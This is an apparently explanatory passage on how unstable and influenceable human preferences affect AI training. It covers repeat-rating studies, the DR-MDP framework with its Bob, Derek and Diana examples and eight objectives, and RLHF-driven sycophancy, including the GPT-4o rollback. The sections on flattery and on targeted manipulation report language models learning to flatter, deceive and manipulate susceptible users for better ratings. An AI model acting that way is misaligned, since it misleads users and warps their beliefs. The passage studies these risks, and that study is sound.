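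If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.6. The researchers use a separate term, "response stability", for the consistency of answers to repeated pairs.

Low model stability doesn't prove that someone changed their rule, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule precisely. Boerstler and colleagues tested the effect of this by simulating participants who always applied the same strict ranking of the facts, then fitting a model to each session of their answers. In the second study, these models agreed with each other on about 89 per cent of pairs, against 80 per cent for models of real people. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore arise without any change in the rule. The nine-point gap between simulated and real participants is still sizeable, given that models of two different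 people agreed on 73 per cent of pairs.

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on both measures. This left 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and about 100 who were stable on only one. They then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. Neural networks trained on a single person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together.

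Some of this gap is unavoidable, since random answers can't be predicted. But error also grew with time. If people only wavered around a fixed rule, a model trained on their first session would predict the fourth as well as the second. For the doubly unstable group, error rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant in three of four tests and narrowly missed significance in the other. Error rose only slowly, though. In a regression for models trained on the first session, it starts at about 24 per cent in this group and increases by a little under one percentage point each time the number of questions doubles. The agreement between a person's session models also fell as the sessions grew further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. So people's preferences probably did drift, even within two weeks, but the drift was small compared with the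 wavering.

### Noise, shortcuts and changes of mind

A developer needs to know why an answer changed, because the right response depends on the reason.

| Why the answer changed | What a series of answers would show | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scattered departures, mostly on close calls | Average them out |
| A simpler rule | Fewer facts affect later choices | Ignore the change if the person was tired, follow it if their view had settled |
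| A change of mind | A switch to a new answer that then lasts | Use the later answers |

Keswani and colleagues argue that the wavering is more than random noise, because people wavered more when they found a pair difficult, considered more facts, or deliberated longer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because the Bradley–Terry model also treats choices as partly random and predicts that people will choose the lower-scored option more often when the two scores are close.

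They also found that the people who gave steady answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one they cared about most. This simplification might come from mental fatigue or from people working out what they think, and the choices alone would look the same either way.

A change of mind is no easier to identify. Among people whose answers and models were both unstable, the estimated importance of each fact changed a lot, and the researchers report that this change correlated strongly (0.74) with the number of sessions. But their measure adds up every change, so it would grow with more sessions even if the estimates only fluctuated around a fixed value. This group also answered faster than people whose answers varied but whose models were stable, which suggests noise.

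*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about similar kidney transplant decisions. Four changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while they were explaining their view. One had dismissed how many hours a patient could work after the transplant, but then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information could change them. If such a person makes a different assumption about the missing information next time, their answer will change even though their values have not.

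The interviews also show how people simplify. One participant considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two. Another, unable to decide, went by the years of life gained. The view about dependents is a considered one that a developer should respect, while relying on years of life looks more like a way to avoid a hard choice. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not check whether any of these views lasted, and asking for reasons may have prompted some of the changes.

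Reasoned changes may also be less common in surveys. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared three kinds of moral question and found similar instability in all of them. Changes of mind in response to reasons could not easily explain this instability.

Paid annotators may also change their answers because they get better at the job. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence in texts and later labeled the same texts again. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was modest (average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44), though higher for experts (0.51) than for others (0.39). The paper notes that perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in skill. Changes can also follow a pattern without being improvements. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide Sumerian myths into segments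 and label each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert used much the same sequence of labels but started it one segment earlier or later.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone, even over many sessions, why a particular person changed their answer. They want researchers to collect reasons as well, and suggest showing some people the inconsistencies in their answers. Asking which answer the person now stands by would at least separate slips from views they would defend. A longer study would also help, because their sessions covered only about eight days, too short a time to see whether a new answer lasts or to observe the changes that come with illness, parenthood or age. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical choices. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or they might see more considerations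 on each side and waver more.

### Repeat ratings of chatbot answers

There is much less evidence about the comparisons that train assistants, because developers rarely show the same answers to the same labeler twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about people. Participants compared pairs of replies to requests from their own ChatGPT history. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had originally called one reply "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

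If the other 32 per cent had all switched sides, 68 per cent agreement would mean that people departed from their usual answer a fifth of the time, more often than on the hard kidney pairs. But some may only have moved to "about the same", and with so few people the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" choices. It predicted 73 per cent of them, close to the 74 per cent rate at which people repeated such choices. Dropping the weak preferences gives cleaner data but removes the close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another.

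Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels record no preference at all. Survey researchers call such a response a "non-attitude". The term goes back to work by Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They may have had no opinion and answered to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

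Some of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same reader may see that answer as balanced one day and evasive another.

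These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of the content. They counted every inconsistency over a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude, though some may have come from inattention.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of requests equivalent, but in 17 per cent of cases the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version. Because the wording changed as well as the occasion, the test measures sensitivity to phrasing more than change over time.

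Other labeling tasks suggest that how consistently people answer depends heavily on what they are judging. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people were highly consistent when they rated how similar two chatbot replies were and later rated the same pair in reverse order. Judging similarity is more descriptive than judging quality. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labeled examples of a stylistic habit in research papers, partly by whether they found it annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times.

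### Ratings revised after using the answer

Labelers don't act on the answers they rate, for example by cooking a recipe or booking a trip. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how people rate an answer once they have had a chance to use it. They built a browser extension that asked people to rate their chatbot conversations on everyday topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When a person later received an email on a related subject, the extension treated it as a sign that they might have acted on the advice and asked whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

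Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32 and raising it in 8. Most changes to the accuracy and relevance ratings were also downward. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant overall change, and only barely (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence because the study had only eight participants and tested five qualities.

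The participants' explanations are more informative. One had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, until a colleague explained that the policy had been repealed. Another raised the score for accuracy after reading papers on the subject. Both changed their ratings because they had learned something that a labeler who rates an answer on the spot cannot know. However, the extension could not detect whether someone had acted on an answer, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight or changed expectations might explain some revisions. When an answer's value depends on later events, asking for ratings more often won't help if people are asked before those events happen.

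### When one answer is enough

Defenders of one-time surveys can point out that people's answers in easy cases are very stable. Boerstler and colleagues agree that a single session may be enough where people have clear preferences, or where little depends on the result, as in choosing between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect stable judgments when one chatbot answer is plainly better than the other. These cases include much ordinary labeling, but they give less reason to expect stable answers on the contested moral and political questions about which developers most want to consult people.

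Another reply is that individual changes of mind cancel out in a large group. Some evidence supports this. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and discussed some of them with a neutral chatbot. Their ratings of those scenarios did not shift overall, though a chatbot instructed to persuade did shift their ratings. One of the two people who labeled stylistic habits changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so the total number of "annoying" labels fell by only one.

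These departures cancel out only if they are balanced, and they may not be. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The scale may explain part of the gap, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting such inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Averages also don't help an assistant that is supposed to follow one person's values.

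Developers could also accept that people's answers vary and model the variation. If someone chooses A over B three times out of four, developers can treat this as a weak preference for A, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is often right when people weigh real considerations differently on different days. But they object that the same result could come from someone with no preference, or from the order in which the options appeared.

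Simulations suggest that the effect of inconsistent answers depends on why they are inconsistent. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that choose each new question based on a person's earlier answers. When simulated people wavered only on close calls, the better method learned their preferences faster than asking random questions did. When the weights they gave to the facts varied from one question to the next, it was faster only if the variation was small. When their values changed greatly partway through and there were many facts to consider, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on outdated answers.

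People who change their answers may sometimes still be consistent. Someone who regards two patients as equally deserving can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without contradiction. A developer who treats either choice as a preference records a ranking the person doesn't hold. Alternatively, the person may be unable to compare the patients, like the migrant torn between freedom and security. Offering one patient an extra month of life would help to tell these cases apart, as the extra thousand dollars did for the migrant. Boerstler and colleagues add that the choice still matters to the patients when the person deciding is indifferent, so a system should at least recognise such cases.

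The most direct remedy is to ask again. If a labeler departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, taking the majority of three sittings reduces the error to about 5 per cent, and five sittings to about 2 per cent. The sittings have to be far enough apart that the same mood doesn't affect them all. Repeating every label would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small sample would show where answers are inconsistent. Majority voting only corrects noise. If someone answers A three times and then B twice because they have changed their mind, the majority is still A, the view they have given up.

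## What an AI should serve when preferences change

Following someone's new preferences seems less safe if the AI system helped to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Suppose a company trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Training would favour soothing her worries if that satisfied her more than constantly urging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with her diet, though this would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

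### A decision process whose judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

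Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has two distinctive parts:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
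- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

An action can therefore change the person's preferences as well as the world. Each version of the person also scores every step, including steps that happen while they are in a different state. In the same way, a sober person can have a firm view about whether a friend should hand them the car keys when they are drunk.

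An ordinary reward function could take θ as one more input, just as a context-sensitive reward takes in the user's situation, but the developer would still have to decide how to score a whole history. Carroll and colleagues prove that θ can always be added this way once the developer has made that decision, but the proof doesn't help the developer make it. A developer who just feeds in the current θ has chosen to let the current version of the person judge each step, which is only one of several options.

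Which preferences an AI serves matters when different versions of a person disagree. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every version of the person that could arise.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows:

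| Action | Original Bob's score | Converted Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Suppose the developer adds up moment-by-moment reward, so that Bob as he is at each step scores that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories costs 100 at first, because the original Bob judges the first step, and then earns 100 at every later step:

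−100 + 100(H − 1)

Over two steps, influencing Bob yields a total reward of 0 and inaction yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. So if the system plans for three or more steps, its best policy is to convert Bob, even though he objects at first.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person's long-run average reward is higher than any the unchanged person could have, influencing the person becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in bringing about the change is lost only once, so its effect on the average disappears over enough steps.

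A defender of moment-by-moment reward could object that the original Bob would score the first step far below −100 if he knew that he faced years as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make sure the conversion still happened, and the original Bob could lower his again, without end.

In another example, the method selects influence even though the person prefers inaction both before and after being changed. The original person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the changed person gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15 points. Two steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25, or 45, because the changed person scores both options higher. This result depends on treating the original person's points as equal in value to the changed person's. Pairwise comparisons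 can't establish that they are equal, for the same reason that such comparisons couldn't fix the value of jokes relative to chemistry lessons.

An alternative is to score every step by the person's original preferences. If Bob starts as a sceptic, the system leaves him alone. But if the developer measures his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him again, because his new preferences don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A more realistic case is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while the user still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns when the user would otherwise have begun to question them.

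### The reluctant poet and the personal trainer

An AI assistant that serves a person's original preferences can still have a reason to change the person, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet he will hate it. An assistant that serves his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this turns him into someone who rejects that ambition and scores every step at −10. Carroll and colleagues show that there is no limit to how unhappy the later person could be in cases of this kind.

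In another example, Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her next time, even if she objects. Many people would let the trainer nudge her, at least a little, but would not let the other system convert Bob. Yet Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases the same scores and probabilities, so any general formula that uses only those must treat Bob and Diana alike.

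A fuller description might distinguish the cases by including that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant for a system that handles open-ended requests. The developers would also still have to decide what was relevant.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table covers the case where Bob starts as a sceptic and the system plans for at least three steps.

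| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours turning people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores every earlier version of the person |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Locks in early views and can make the later person miserable |
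| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Gives up on helping people to change for the better, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences unaltered | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Misses delayed harms and limits what the AI can do |
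| Privileged reward | One version that the developer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Requires the developer to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version, compared with having no AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Gives every version a veto |

An AI with an objective that would lead it to convert Bob would also nudge Diana, while an AI with an objective that would lead it to leave Bob alone would also leave Diana on the couch. Privileged reward is the only objective that could handle both cases as most people would like, and only because the developer supplies the right answer each time.

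Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, named after Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if every version of the person would give it at least as high a total as inaction. From the policies that qualify, the system picks one that no other can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The would-be cook, the would-be teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. In Bob's case, showing him a single conspiracy theory lowers the original Bob's total by 110, so inaction is the only policy that qualifies. The rule also prevents the AI from nudging Diana.

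Some of the objectives resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward, because users click according to how they feel at that moment. RLHF for chatbots resembles both final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them, and myopic reward, because they judge one answer at a time. Carroll and colleagues say that these matches depend on idealised assumptions. In particular, a paid labeler who rates somebody else's conversation is not the person being helped. Training on those ratings rewards an AI for influencing the labeler, but rewards it for influencing users only if the same tricks work on both. This protection for users weakens when companies train on users' own ratings.

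### Why shorter horizons and retraining leave the problem open

Converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third step, so a developer might train the system to look just one or two steps ahead. This removes some bad incentives. The system can't learn influence that takes longer than its horizon, and influence that sharply lowers reward at first is no longer worthwhile.

But some harms arrive late, and a system that plans over a short horizon misses them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can offer news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases users more at first but later leaves them disillusioned with whatever the site recommends. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further will choose news until near the end. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could also allow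 a recommender to find slower strategies, such as getting people addicted. It is still uncertain whether real recommenders have learned such strategies.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A video site might always pick the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and regularly retrain its predictions on the results. These predictions already account for later videos, because the length of a session depends on what comes afterwards, even though the site picks one video at a time. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining would lead to the same policy as long-term reinforcement learning if the predictions were accurate enough. Real predictions are noisier, and audiences change, which may weaken the effect.

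Retraining is also the natural way to address lock-in, since a developer can measure people's preferences again every few months. This helps people whose preferences changed for reasons of their own, such as a new job or an illness. It doesn't help Bob, because once converted, he will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will accurately reflect that preference.

### Which changes should count

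Philosophers have long debated which of a person's preferences deserve weight, and some of their arguments tell against particular objectives in the table.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about adaptive preferences. People who live with lasting deprivation often reduce their desires to what seems possible, so a woman who has never expected fair pay or safety at home may say that she is content. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going, and proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. This counts against final reward, which would give the highest score to an AI that taught people to expect less. It also counts against treating life without the AI as a neutral baseline. If someone has already learned from that life to accept mistreatment, an AI that leaves her preferences alone preserves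 that acceptance, and ParetoUD rules out any help that she would reject given her present outlook. The danger in setting such preferences aside is paternalism, because a developer could dismiss any contented user as badly adapted.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a difficulty for initial reward. Some choices, such as whether to have a child, lead to experiences that people can't imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. People asked for their preferences in advance therefore answer without knowing what the options are like. Paul suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. An assistant could ask a user that question without predicting the answer.

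In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguished desires that depend on their own persistence from desires that don't. Someone who wants a swim this afternoon usually doesn't care about having one after the wish has passed. Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and his desire may not depend on its own persistence. If it doesn't, the assistant has a reason to honor his early wish that it would not have for an ordinary one. But it is far from clear that this reason outweighs years of misery.

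Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that people weight the values of their past, present and future selves and combine them. The weights are hard to set. In a crude version, both Bobs score every step and their scores count equally. Showing conspiracy theories then averages 0 per step and doing nothing averages −45, so on this calculation the system should show them. Doing nothing scores higher only if the original Bob gets at least about 65 per cent of the weight. Like real-time reward, the calculation assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale.

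Nora Ammann argues in *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024) that, roughly, a change in someone's values is legitimate to the extent that the person was able to direct it. On this view, it matters whether Bob went looking for the material, heard the objections and could have stopped, or whether a recommender gradually removed everything else from his screen. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the reward functions in a DR-MDP can't directly express a preference about how the AI changes someone, and suggest extending them. Looking at how a change came about also seems the most promising way to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because it doesn't require the developer to decide which version of a person is the true one.

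### Flattery as a product of feedback

The arguments so far are about what training would reward. The clearest evidence that human feedback can distort a commercial chatbot concerns sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes or feels, even when the user is wrong.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reports that the chatbot's new memory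 feature strengthened the effect, and that OpenAI released the update because it had tested well, although some experts had raised concerns about how the model communicated.

The users who rated the chatbot were also the people it was affecting, so the protection that separate labelers provide was gone. We can't tell from this episode how much the ratings alone contributed, because several changes were made at once. The episode is also an example of a model adapting to users' preferences, which is different from changing them.

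Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when reward training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider requests in which the user states or implies a false belief, and compare the reward model's scores for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. For example, if a model agrees 20 per cent of the time before reward training, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, ideal training with a KL penalty of β = 1 raises agreement to 29 per cent. A weaker penalty of β = 0.1 raises it to 97 per cent. If the corrections score 0.5 more instead, training at β = 0.1 reduces agreement to well under 1 per cent. Training therefore favours whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher, but has little effect if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief.

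Strong training favours the highest-scoring answers above all. When scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can therefore increase sycophancy, even if corrections score better on average.

The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistake, such as a wrong suggested answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had another model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest. So preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic,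 but the one model they tested that had been through full reward training was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

The bias in the reward comes from the people who make the comparisons. A labeler may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, because that person probably still holds any misconceptions in the request. They didn't test this, but it fits OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings.

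They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its level before reward training. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they leave testing it in practice to others. The test requires a program that can recognise false beliefs and agreement with them, often when both are only implied, and a model in training may learn to exploit that program's errors.

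Feedback can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Extra safety training and AI judges helped in some settings, but in others led to subtler manipulation. Susceptible users may be harder to identify among real people, but the result suggests that a developer who checks only a chatbot's average behaviour could miss the manipulation.

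### How far chatbots change people's views

An incentive to influence people matters more if the influence works, and it can. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot shifted people's moral ratings when researchers instructed it to persuade them.

Reward training includes no such instruction. It favours whatever earns approval, which may mean agreeing with the user. Flattery supports beliefs that people already hold, so they resist it less. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which even an ideally rational user could gradually come to believe something false while talking to a chatbot. A simulation can't show how often this happens to real people.

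Technology can also change people without arguing for anything. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised study conducted before the 2018 US elections in which people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. An average can hide large effects on a few people. If a chatbot moved one user in fifty by 50 points and did not affect the others, the average change would be one point. Williams, Carroll and colleagues' simulations give some reason to look for this pattern. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the rollback, so even a rare or slight effect could involve millions of them.

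### Rules for influence

Kanwal and Tran think that trying to keep AI from influencing people's preferences is hopeless, because every tool shapes what its users notice and want. They would have developers govern that influence. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, they describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. The AI should improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

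- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should not, at the end, wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: it should not change preferences too much or too fast, compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

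Bob's case shows why Kanwal and Tran need several constraints. He would pass the test of reflective endorsement after his conversion, because the converted Bob is glad of it, so that test has the same weakness as final reward. Epistemic integrity would protect him because conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate. A strict limit on influence would also protect him. The limit could be looser for Diana. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, and suggest that an educational AI might be held to the standard of a human tutor. An AI personal trainer could similarly be held to the standard of a good human trainer, who would nudge clients.

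The constraints therefore allow distinctions that a single objective can't make, but only because someone chooses the baselines and limits separately for each use. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and leave open how to measure conflict or regret, how much influence is too much, and what the baseline should be. They report no experiments. They also recognise that a baseline of no intervention is a bad choice for people whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, which is close to Sen and Nussbaum's point.

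Some of the details need work. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, E is the expected preference state under each, and d is a measure of distance. The AI must keep Δ below a limit at every step and keep its sum below a budget. Since the formula compares averages, an AI that was equally likely to push a user to the political left or the right could register no influence at all. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would close that gap. The limit on inner conflict could also cause trouble if developers set it too strictly. A good adviser sometimes points out that a person's conduct doesn't fit their values, and this creates conflict before it resolves any.

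Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction, a problem that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge themselves. The main difference is that Kanwal and Tran go on to accept that developers must make moral judgments about influence, and try to state those judgments in a form that people can inspect and dispute. This is better than leaving them hidden in a reward function, but it is still far from a method that a company could apply.

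### Helping a friend who is changing

Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends, children and patients whose preferences change, even without a theory of which version of the person should prevail. Societies also hold elections despite Arrow's theorem. An AI might likewise aim for trade-offs that most people would find acceptable, even if none is optimal.

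This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks developers must solve the philosophical problem first. A friend of Alice's would probably remind her of her earlier request, find out whether something had changed, and then help her order the burger, though perhaps more reluctantly if it was her fifth that week. None of the eight objectives describes this behaviour, but a developer could write it down as a standard for an assistant or collect examples of it.

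The comparison is less reassuring about the systems companies build now. Alice's friend has known her for years, will have to face her if things go badly, and is only one of several people who advise her. If the friend starts to flatter her, others may point it out. An assistant may deal with millions of people in the same way, so a bad habit affects all of them at once. If its training rewarded their approval, that training also steadily pushed it toward telling them what they like to hear.

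## Why maximising reward can erase minority preferences

When people prefer different answers, training an assistant to win approval also affects how often it gives each one. If 70 per cent of labelers prefer coffee and 30 per cent prefer tea, the trained assistant might suggest tea 30 per cent of the time, or almost never. With only two answers, we can work out which with simple algebra.

### The best policy for two answers

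Let q be the probability that the trained model suggests coffee, and q₀ the probability that the reference model does. The scores of coffee and tea are r₁ and r₂. With only two answers, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence becomes

q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₂ − β[q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

At the best value of q, a tiny change in q makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

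r₁ − r₂ = β[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))]

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of labelers who prefer coffee. Substituting this and removing the logarithms gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The fraction q/(1 − q) is the odds of coffee. The trained model's odds are the labelers' odds raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the reference model's odds. With more than two answers, the best probability for each answer y is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

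Suppose the reference model suggests each drink half the time, so that its odds are 1. If labelers split 51–49, their odds are about 1.041. A β of 0.1 raises this to the tenth power, which is about 1.5, and a β of 0.01 raises it to the hundredth power, which is about 55. The trained model then suggests coffee this often:

| β | Labelers split 51–49 | Labelers split 70–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 52% |
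| 1 | 51% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | Almost 100% |

At β = 1, the model's answers match the labelers' preferences. With a weaker penalty, the answer preferred by a small majority can make up nearly all of the model's output. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if the reference model gives two answers equally often, a reward difference of only 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer who doubles every score has to double β to get the same model.

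These figures assume that training reaches its optimum. Developers usually stop before then, so the effect is milder. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early doesn't change the distribution that training is heading towards.

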